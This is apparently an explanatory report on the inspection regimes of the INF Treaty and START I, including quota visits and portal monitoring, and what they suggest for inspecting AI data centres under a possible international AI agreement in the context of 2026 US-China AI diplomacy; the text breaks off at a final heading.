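# Inspections after elimination in the INF and START treaties, and a fixed inspection period for data centres in an AI agreement

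## Why inspectors stay after the weapons are gone

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) were agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear missile forces. Under both treaties, each side sent inspectors to the other's missile sites, and the visits continued for years after the cuts were complete. An *inspection tail* is a fixed period in which inspectors keep access after a state has carried out its main obligation or after that obligation has ended. An agreement on artificial intelligence could also include one, since a state might close or restrict its largest data centres and bring them back into full use some months later.

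### What the two treaties required

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the types affected: the American Pershing ballistic missiles and BGM-109G cruise missile, and the Soviet SS-20 and five other Soviet types. The SS-20 had especially alarmed Western Europe. It carried three warheads, and its crews could hide it and move it quickly. The treaty also barred both sides from building or flight-testing such missiles again.

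The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the Atomic Archive's page on the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991, three weeks before the deadline.

START I capped strategic weapons, which could reach the other country's homeland, whereas the INF Treaty had banned the weapons it covered. Each side could keep up to 1,600 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 6,000 warheads. Checking what every bomber carried was too difficult, so the treaty set rules for how many warheads each would count as. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) explains, an American heavy bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150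 such bombers. The treaty was signed in 1991, but the collapse of the Soviet Union delayed its entry into force until 1994. The parties completed the reductions in 2001, then kept to the limits and continued inspections for eight more years.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 1991 |
| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 | 1994 |
| Elimination or reductions complete | May 1991 | 2001 |
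| End of inspections | 31 May 2001 | December 2009 |
| End of the treaty | US withdrawal, 2 August 2019 | Expiry, December 2009 |

INF inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was eliminated. The ban on the missiles stayed in force for another eighteen years without inspections. It ended when the United States withdrew, saying that a Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, which Russia denied.

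### What destruction leaves open

Inspectors who watch a crew destroy a missile can confirm only that one declared missile is gone. The owner may have left other missiles off its list, and it could build more the following year and station them at empty bases. The INF Treaty also let both sides keep the warheads and refit them for systems that it did not cover.

A ban on possession has no end date, unlike a programme of destruction. The negotiators of the INF Treaty designed its verification to confirm that the declared missiles were eliminated within three years and that nobody possessed any afterwards. When the last SS-20 was eliminated, most of the work of verifying the ban remained. A few months later the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and the former Soviet sites open to inspection were now in six countries: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

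START I gave inspectors a different reason to stay. The INF Treaty allowed no missiles of the banned types after 1991, so a single one found in service at a former base would have been a violation. Under START I each side kept a working arsenal and went on maintaining, moving and replacing its weapons. An inspector who found a missile could not tell whether it was a violation without checking it against the count. Both sides reached the ceiling in 2001 but could have exceeded it later, so inspections were still needed.

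Both treaties relied on declarations, which are each party's formal lists of the items a treaty limits and the places that hold them. A listed place is a *declared site*. START I also required each side to report changes. The list gives inspectors something definite to check and makes any unlisted missile suspicious, whatever the explanation.

In an on-site inspection, officials of one party enter another party's territory to see for themselves what is there. The INF Treaty was the first between the United States and the Soviet Union to combine these inspections with extensive exchanges of data. Inspectors made baseline visits in 1988 to establish the size and location of each force, and later made short-notice visits, up to a yearly quota.

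*National technical means* are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. A state can use them without the other side's permission, and they can cover a whole country, but a satellite photograph shows little of what is inside a building. START I therefore combined them with on-site inspections and prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors.

Governments were reluctant to admit inspectors long before either treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and they could also use the visit to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover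 underground tests. Daley argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would tolerate. How long inspections should continue after elimination is the same kind of judgement.

### Why AI proposals start from data centres

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of networked computers, with their power supply and cooling. The data centres that matter here hold thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running large AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

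In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what goes into an AI model is hard to inspect, because software can be copied in seconds and fits on a disk. Chips are easier to inspect because they are expensive, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Daley adds that a large cluster is a visible industrial installation because it needs power, cooling and networking.

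Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by current standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

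Some rough arithmetic shows why size matters so much. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might get half of that. Sixteen chips would then need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 5 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years, to reach the upper limit. Ten thousand chips would get there in a little over two days. A rule about large sites therefore catches most of what such an agreement is meant to catch, and leaves small owners alone. It also means that a big site could break the rule between one inspection and the next, which is presumably part of why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves can take over some of the work.

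The comparison with missiles is weakest on use, because an SS-20 had one purpose, while a cluster of AI chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley warns that an inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn which facilities do national-security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. A fixed limit on training runs also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because a run that stays under the threshold produces a stronger model than the negotiators had in mind.

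The main proposals also involve little destruction. Scher and colleagues would keep existing AI services running, so most of the chips would stay on under supervision. This is closer to START I, under which inspectors repeatedly counted a permitted arsenal, than to the INF Treaty. INF-style elimination would apply mainly to sites that a state agreed to close.

### Inspection after elimination and inspection after withdrawal

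"Continued access" can mean two quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A *post-elimination inspection* takes place after the weapons are gone but while the treaty is still in force. An American visit to a former SS-20 base in Russia in 1996, five years after the last SS-20 was eliminated, would be an example. Russia was still bound by the treaty's ban and had the right to send its own inspectors to American sites.

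A *post-withdrawal inspection* takes place on the territory of a state that has left the agreement. Suppose a government withdraws from an AI agreement in 2030, and in 2031 foreign inspectors enter one of its declared data centres under a right the agreement promised them. By then the host has left the main bargain and may get nothing in return for letting them in.

The INF Treaty and START I are direct precedents for the first kind only. Inspections under the INF Treaty had been over for almost eighteen years when the United States gave its six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. START I expired, and its inspections ended with it. Neither treaty gave inspectors a right to enter a state that had left. The record of the two treaties can show how inspectors and hosts behaved when both still had reasons to cooperate, but it cannot settle whether a treaty could create such a right,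 which is a separate legal question.

### AI agreements in December 2026

No agreement that lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres appears to be in force. Any serious agreement would need the United States and China, which have a dialogue and a hotline.

The United States and China announced both after a summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House called the first the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue. The two statements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise similar. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major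 breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same outlet's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the condition under which Daley expects monitoring to fail. A state that thinks its lead may become permanent has little reason to warn its rival about what it is doing.

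Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would be awkward to inspect, because it concerns who gives an order and leaves inspectors nothing to count at a declared site. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

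Pressure for something stronger comes partly from inside the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) described as a break with years of feuding.

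Supporting a slower pace does not necessarily mean supporting inspections abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, set out a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and he named verification of compliance as a serious difficulty. The first step involves something like inspectors. Anthropic has voluntarily begun giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, but the arrangement gives no foreign government any rights. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted safety coordination with China alongside continued export controls on it.

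A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders argued that the ban would eventually need Chinese cooperation, and cited as a model the nuclear treaty that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

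The most detailed plan for inspectors at data centres is still the one by Scher and colleagues. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, that it would mean giving up the American lead, and that it could leak sensitive information. Daley's test case is more modest. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but the agreement would not limit what either could build. He presents it as a way to think through the problem, and no government has taken it up.

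Researchers disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about how close the technical side is to being ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to process the results without exposing secrets. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were more cautious in late November 2026. The mechanisms they reviewed vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and the companies that run the machines.

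## How the INF Treaty's thirteen years of site visits worked

Article XI of the INF Treaty, which NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987) reproduces in full, set out which places inspectors could enter, for what purpose and until when. An attached protocol fixed the procedure almost hour by hour. Most inspection rights ended within months of the last missile's elimination, but until 31 May 2001 each country could still make a yearly quota of short-notice visits and keep permanent inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

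In a Memorandum of Understanding, the two sides listed the numbers and dimensions of their missiles and launchers and marked the boundaries of each declared site. The United States declared 31 sites, some of them in five allied countries in Western Europe. Counts of the Soviet sites, which included several in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, range from 117 to 133, depending on whether they cover places or the separate activities at them. Inspectors could visit only the declared sites. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, said in *The INF Treaty* that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" arrangement.

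### Baseline, elimination and close-out

Inspectors first checked the declared figures. Between 1 July and the end of August 1988, each side could make a *baseline inspection* of every listed site except the missile production plants. The first American team went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. On the same day, 50 Soviet inspectors landed at an air base in California, according to a State Department fact sheet of May 2001. American teams averaged about two inspections a day during this period.

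The inspectors also needed reference measurements. The Soviet side at first told the Americans that crews never took an SS-20 out of its launch canister because the missile became too unstable. Lajoie recalled that the Soviets eventually relented, and the inspectors weighed and measured the missile's two stages with their own instruments. Later teams used those figures as their reference.

Paragraph 7 of Article XI required each side to watch the other destroy its missiles, in what were called *elimination inspections*. The host announced an elimination at least 30 days ahead, and the inspecting side gave at least 72 hours' notice of its team of up to 20 people. Inspectors checked the items against the notification, watched the agreed procedure and signed a report. American crews drained the fuel from cruise missiles and sawed them in half, usually in weekend batches that ran for 48 hours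 without a break. They bolted Pershing rocket motors to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings. During the first six months only, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Paragraph 8 let inspectors confirm the destruction of some other items, such as training missiles, afterwards.

A *close-out inspection* under paragraph 4 confirmed the elimination of a whole site. The owner could declare a base eliminated once it had removed the missiles, launchers and equipment, destroyed the support structures, and stopped all related activity there. The other side had 60 days from the scheduled elimination date to send a team. If it didn't, the site counted as eliminated when the 60 days ended.

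The Federation of American Scientists' *Routine Closeout Inspections* describes one such closure, at Novosysoyevka, a base for shorter-range SS-12 missiles in the Soviet Far East. On 1 July 1988 a train left with 14 launchers for an elimination site in Belorussia, 7,200 kilometres away. Another took 20 missiles 4,200 kilometres to Kazakhstan, and the remaining 17 missiles left within a week. An American team under Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan assembled in Washington in mid-August and flew out through San Francisco and Tokyo. It carried out the close-out inspection on 1 October, spending 24 hours at the base.

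Bases remained subject to inspection after they closed. Paragraph 5 of Article XI had one part for active sites and one for former sites, and a close-out moved a base from the first to the second. Lajoie gave the example of a closed base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium. American inspectors could still return to it at any time during the thirteen years.

### The quota

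Short-notice inspections began after the baseline period. Each side had the same allowance, which fell in two steps.

| Treaty years | Visits a year | Total for the period |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 to May 1991 | 20 | 60 |
| June 1991 to May 1996 | 15 | 75 |
| June 1996 to May 2001 | 10 | 50 |
| All thirteen years | | 185 |

Of the 185 visits, 125, or about two-thirds, fell after the deadline for eliminating the missiles. The treaty set the quota per calendar year, but the inspection agency counted by treaty years, which ran from June to May.

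The two sides had equal quotas, but these covered a larger share of the American sites. With 15 visits a year, Soviet inspectors could reach about half of the 31 American sites, while American inspectors could reach roughly one in nine of the Soviet sites, which were also much farther apart. The falling quotas suggest that the negotiators expected less need for visits as the bases emptied. Lajoie expected this too, predicting early in the treaty's life that within three years his agency would have "a very modest mission".

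No more than half of a year's visits could take place in any one *basing country*, the treaty's term for an ally that hosted a superpower's missiles. So in a year when Soviet inspectors were allowed 20 short-notice visits in total, they could make at most ten to West Germany. The rule presumably spared a single ally from taking most of the inspections on another government's behalf. The cap did not apply to visits within the United States or the Soviet Union.

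The quota covered operating bases and most of the places that supported them, including repair plants, training schools, storage depots, test ranges and the factories that made launchers. Missile production plants were exempt, even after they had stopped making the banned types. At the plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah, inspectors saw only what came out of the gates. The treaty also expressly barred inspectors from research launch sites, where each side could keep a total of up to 35 fixed launchers for booster rockets used only in research. The quota covered elimination facilities only after they had closed, though foreign inspectors were often there while they were operating.

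### One visit from landing to report

The inspection protocol in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* sets the timetable for a short-notice visit. At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting side notified the host through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that the two governments had agreed in 1987 to set up for exchanging official notices. The notice gave the point of entry, the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the hour at which the team leader would name the site, which the notice did not identify.

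Escorts met the inspectors' aircraft and examined their equipment. Between four and 24 hours after the scheduled landing, the team leader gave the place name and coordinates of the site to be inspected. The host then had one hour to stop any missile, launcher or support equipment covered by the treaty from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the inspection agency's official history, these inspections were called "short-notice" because of the nine-hour limit.

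After the inspectors arrived, the host had up to an hour for briefings and safety instructions. The inspection could then last up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed. No team extended a visit in the first three years.

Under this timetable, the host knew at least 20 hours ahead (16 before landing and four after) that inspectors would visit a site. It learned which site at most ten hours before the inspection began, and an hour after learning this it could no longer lawfully move a missile out. The point of entry narrowed the possibilities, because a team had to land at the one nearest to its target. A team that landed in Moscow could be going to any of 72 sites in the western Soviet Union, while one that landed at Ulan-Ude, east of Lake Baikal, could be going to any of 33 in Siberia and the Far East.

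A team had at most ten members, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. Lajoie said an American team usually had a lieutenant colonel or naval commander in charge, a civilian deputy, two military linguists, analysts from various agencies, and some young soldiers and airmen from the Pershing and cruise missile units that were then disbanding. The soldiers and airmen knew from experience how a missile base ran. The agency added specialists to suit the site, so a team visiting an SS-20 base would include more people who knew the SS-20.

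Inspectors carried their equipment by hand. Harahan lists tape measures, a plumb bob, torches, compasses, tamper-indicating seals, four heavy-duty portable scales, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector. Apart from the detector, this was what Harahan calls a "low" technology approach, and it suited the job because missiles are large. Inspectors could enter any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a missile, a missile stage or a launcher, but could only measure the outside of anything smaller. They could also patrol the perimeter, post people at the exits and search departing vehicles.

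The rules differed between active and former bases. At an active base, the escort gave the inspectors a count of the treaty items and a diagram of their locations, and the inspectors could take their own measurements. At a former base, the host took all the measurements at the inspectors' request. If inspectors there found a covered object as large as a missile, the host had to satisfy them that it was not one, for instance by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object.

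Only the host could take photographs, using the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a print. If an escort could not clear up an inspector's question on the spot, the question and the photograph went into the report. The two governments could then raise the question in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva.

The team leader had two hours after the inspection to hand over a written report in English and Russian. It had to be factual and give the site, the type of inspection, the number of treaty items seen and any measurements taken. The host could add written comments. The team leader and an escort signed the report, and each side kept a copy. Lajoie sent the findings to Washington, where others, not the inspectors, judged whether the host was complying with the treaty.

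A short-notice quota team then had to return to its point of entry and leave the country within 24 hours. Baseline and close-out teams could go straight on to another site, but quota teams could not, so each of the 185 quota visits required a separate trip.

### Getting there in nine hours

Harahan notes that neither country could have met the nine-hour deadline without aircraft, and both assigned planes to the work. The US Air Force gave the flights priority and kept backup aircraft available. A Soviet team that landed at Dulles airport near Washington might ask for a site in Oklahoma, Alabama, Florida, Texas or Maryland. Only the Maryland site was within easy reach by road, and the escorts had to take the team to the others by plane and then bus. The Soviet Union used Il-62, Tu-134 and Tu-154 airliners. The farthest site it had to reach from Moscow was Bayram-Ali, in Turkmenistan.

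Diplomatic approval for a special flight into the Soviet Union normally took up to 30 days, which would have made 16 hours' notice worthless. Before the inspections started, the two sides therefore agreed on standard air routes and permanent clearance numbers. They also gave up the usual practice of putting a host-country pilot or navigator on board, except on American cargo flights to Votkinsk.

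Lajoie's staff concluded that American inspection teams starting from the United States would risk missing their time slots, so the agency set up forward bases, called gateways, at Frankfurt in West Germany and at Yokota, near Tokyo. Teams collected their equipment there, flew to the Soviet Union, and came back for a debriefing before the next trip. The US embassy in Moscow had no room under its staff ceiling for the people who had to meet each aircraft, so the two governments raised the ceiling by six. The only Americans posted to Ulan-Ude were a married couple, a Foreign Service officer and a Navy construction specialist.

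The host paid for the visitors' meals, lodging and transport inside the country. The visitors paid for fuelling and servicing their own aircraft.

### SS-20 bases with new missiles in them

The treaty let the owner convert an old base to other military uses if it gave 30 days' notice and stated the purpose. The United States converted none of its bases. The Soviet Union converted some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range of about 10,500 kilometres, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

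The SS-20 and SS-25 both travelled on mobile launchers in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that a canister supposedly holding an SS-25 might hold an SS-20. Opening every canister would have settled the question but also exposed a legal weapon in current service. The protocol limited inspectors to examining such canisters from the outside.

Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart through the canister wall because the SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three, which produced different patterns of fast neutrons. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and Soviet escorts confirmed the data. At later visits to converted bases, inspectors could measure each canister and compare the result with the benchmark. If the reading differed by no more than 50 per cent, both sides treated the missile as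 legal; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have the host open it.

A neutron reading is an indirect test because it detects the warheads, not the missile underneath. An SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed, which may be one reason for the random opening. Still, the procedure let inspectors check a working base without looking inside every weapon on it. Of all INF visits, these are the most similar to inspecting an operating data centre, where the inspector must establish that a prohibited activity is absent while a similar, permitted one continues.

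Inspectors could not enter SS-25 bases that had never held INF missiles. Instead, up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a named base and bring the missiles into the open, where satellites could photograph them. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply and had to leave everything on view until twelve hours after the request. This right expired after three years at the latest, in mid-1991, so unlike the quota visits, it did not outlast the elimination period.

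### One partner becomes twelve

Short-notice inspections went ahead on schedule through the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. But the INF Treaty had no article on what should happen if a party broke up, as the Soviet Union did that December.

The United States held that the Soviet obligations had passed to twelve of the new states. It left out the three Baltic countries because it had never recognised their absorption into the Soviet Union. Steven Steiner, who led the American delegation to the Special Verification Commission from 1988 to 2002, recounts in *Forgotten Parties to the INF* (Budjeryn and Steiner, 2019) that Belarus invited the successor states to a meeting in Minsk in 1992, and the Americans came to explain that the ban applied to all twelve. Six of them had no INF sites, so the United States did not propose to inspect them.

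Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan had one site each. The Americans offered not to inspect them as long as they remained closed. In return, they asked both governments to state that they did not intend to inspect the United States, which they would have had a right to do as successor states.

The Americans insisted on using every visit they were entitled to in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. The INF missiles were already gone, and Steiner's explanation has more to do with START I. That treaty was not yet ratified, but it would limit weapons in all four countries, and its inspection rules drew heavily on the INF text. Steiner did not want the four countries to pick up "bad habits" before START I took effect.

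Continuing inspections with four successor states took a good deal of administration. The parties had to agree on who would pay for what, set up communications links with three new capitals, and open points of entry at Minsk, Kiev and Almaty. Moscow and Ulan-Ude continued to serve the Russian sites. As a result, the host side could now tell from an American team's choice of airport which country it was going to inspect. The four states agreed among themselves how to divide the visits to American sites.

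The arrangement stayed in place until the inspections ended. In December 2000 the five countries signed an agreement on ending them, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported at the time. The last visits to American sites took place in the week of 14 May 2001.

### How many visits they made

*INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (On-Site Inspection Agency, 1994) has the best evidence on the number of inspections, in a table that breaks them down up to June of that year.

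| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice quota | 105 | 105 |
| Total without continuous monitoring | 459 | 275 |
| Continuous monitoring at the two plants | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

Three years at 20 visits a year and three at 15 make 105, so both sides had used their full quota, including every visit available in the three years since the last missile was destroyed. The figures also indicate that the successor states shared the old Soviet quota, and that the United States did not gain a separate quota for each of them.

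Official totals for the thirteen years contradict each other. In a speech in Moscow on 21 May 2001, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Steiner said the United States had conducted 540 inspections and the other parties 311. The State Department's fact sheet, released five days earlier, listed 851 by the United States and 540 by the other side. Some later accounts used the fact sheet's figures, including Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001), which added them to get 1,391.

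The 1994 table makes it possible to test them. By then the baseline, elimination and close-out work was over, and apart from the monitoring at the two plants only quota visits remained. Each side had two more years at 15 and five at 10:

2 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 80 visits.

The American total could therefore have reached at most 459 + 80 = 539, and the Soviet side's 275 + 80 = 355. Steiner's 540 for the United States is one above the maximum, which a counting error or an extra visit could explain, and his 311 for the Soviet side is within range. The fact sheet's figures do not fit these limits. An American total of 851 would have required 392 more inspections when only 80 were left. Including the monitoring at the plants does not explain the figures, because on that basis the Soviet side had already reached 554 by 1994, more than the 540 that the fact sheet gave for all thirteen years.

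Steiner's two numbers add up to exactly 851. The fact sheet seems to have mistakenly given the combined total as the American one, and the American total as the other side's. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) quoted a Russian general who put his own side's inspections at 440. That figure remains unexplained, because it is too high if the monitoring at the plants is excluded and too low if it is included.

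If Steiner's figures are right, the United States made practically all of its 80 remaining visits in the last seven years, but its partners made only about 36 of theirs (311 − 275), for a total of some 141 out of 185 over the whole period. Steiner does not mention the gap. Money is an obvious guess, since all four governments were short of it in the 1990s and each visit meant flying a team across an ocean. They may also have seen little point in returning to American bases that had held no missiles for years.

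## Permanent inspectors at the Votkinsk and Magna plants

Paragraph 6 of Article XI of the INF Treaty created a right called *portal monitoring* for missile production plants, which the treaty's short-notice quota visits did not cover. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's plants. They watched the gates and patrolled the fence day and night but could not go inside. Like the quota visits, the monitoring could continue for thirteen years after the treaty took effect.

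On 2 July 1988 Colonel Douglas Englund took 24 American inspectors to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The same day, Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with 21 Soviet inspectors at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah.

### A legal missile that looked like a banned one

Votkinsk had assembled three of the banned missile types, including the SS-20. It was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union was moving into some of the old SS-20 bases. Soviet negotiators had said they meant to keep building it, and Article VI of the treaty allowed this. Each side could produce a permitted missile with one stage that was "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, as long as no other stage resembled a banned one.

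The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history, describes how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. Their first stages looked alike, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar rail cars. They differed mainly above the first stage. The SS-20 had two stages, with a second stage 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 3.07 metres long. Inspectors at the gate therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in second-stage length while the missile was in a sealed canister inside a rail car.

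The American fear that the Soviets could hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, which led to the neutron readings at converted bases, also applied at the factory. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) pointed out that it was unclear why anyone would hide a less capable missile in place of a more capable one. However, the SS-20 carried three warheads to the SS-25's one.

Occasional visits would not have worked well at these plants. A short-notice team could count what was at a base on a given day, but a factory's products leave continuously, and a host with 20 hours' warning could hold back a shipment until the inspectors had gone.

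### Sorting the traffic at the gate

The inspection protocol, which the Reagan Library (1987) reproduces with the treaty, required the host to arrange its plant so that a small team could watch it. The host had to maintain a perimeter and send every vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, through a single portal. The portal could have no more than one railway line and one road, within 50 metres of each other. The plant could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and no aircraft could land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

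Before a large, heavy shipment reached the portal, the host had to declare whether it contained a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as a banned one. What the inspectors could do next depended on the vehicle and the declaration:

- If the vehicle was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or stage, they let it go.
- If it was big enough but the host declared no missile, they could look inside. The host then had to show that any large container or covered object was something else.
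- If the host declared a missile, they could measure the canister from outside and make an image of its contents.

Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened. The missile stayed inside while they measured the length and diameter of its stages. They had to confirm that the missile was not banned and that no more than one of its stages resembled a stage of a banned missile.

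The Americans could choose which canisters to open, so the Soviet side could never be sure that a hidden SS-20 would get through. But eight openings are a thin sample. Suppose that 80 missiles left the plant in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If one was an SS-20, the chance of opening its canister would be 8 in 80, or 10 per cent. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be

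1 − (70/80 × 69/79 × … × 63/73) ≈ 0.67.

The openings could therefore deter large-scale cheating but would probably miss a single banned missile. An imaging machine could check every missile that left, which helps explain why the United States wanted one so much.

The two governments revised the gate procedures on 21 December 1989 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes. They gave up weighing vehicles at both plants. In exchange, inspectors at Votkinsk could look inside every rail car at least 14 metres long and every lorry with a cargo section at least that long. Either side could cancel the exchange on six months' notice and go back to weighing once both had agreed on the sensors. The negotiators made these changes in the Special Verification Commission without reopening the treaty.

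### Magna and reciprocity

Paragraph 6 gave each side the right to monitor any plant where the other assembled a ground-launched ballistic missile with a lookalike stage. The United States had no such plant, so this right alone would have had American inspectors living at Votkinsk with no Soviet counterparts in the United States. The paragraph therefore required a side without such a plant to open an agreed former production plant instead. The Americans offered Hercules Plant Number 1, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987.

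Magna was still a working plant. It covered 185 acres inside a two-mile fence, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors monitored all departing traffic, at first by eye. They looked for anything as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. The 1989 memorandum lowered the length they looked for to 3.25 metres.

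| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
| Banned products made there earlier | SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23 missiles | Pershing II rocket motors |
| Exits | One portal with a railway line and a road | One portal with a road, and two other exits |
| Minimum length for opening a vehicle, from December 1989 | 14 metres | 3.25 metres |
| Television cameras, mid-1989 | 28 | 4 |
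| X-ray imaging | From March 1990 | None |

The Soviet side could have installed its own imaging machine, but under the memorandum it agreed not to. In return, its inspectors could look directly at every missile or stage above the size limit. Either side could end this arrangement too, with nine months' notice. American officials had already guessed in 1989 that the Soviets would never install a machine.

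The two teams also differed in how they measured vehicles. The American inspectors at Votkinsk used an infrared scanner to measure each lorry and rail car, and a computer worked out from the dimensions whether the vehicle could hold a banned item. The Soviet inspectors at Magna used a long pole with black and white stripes. According to the Los Angeles Times, one lesson of the first year was that the United States had sometimes resorted to technological "overkill", and that complicated instruments had caused delays.

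### Living at the gate

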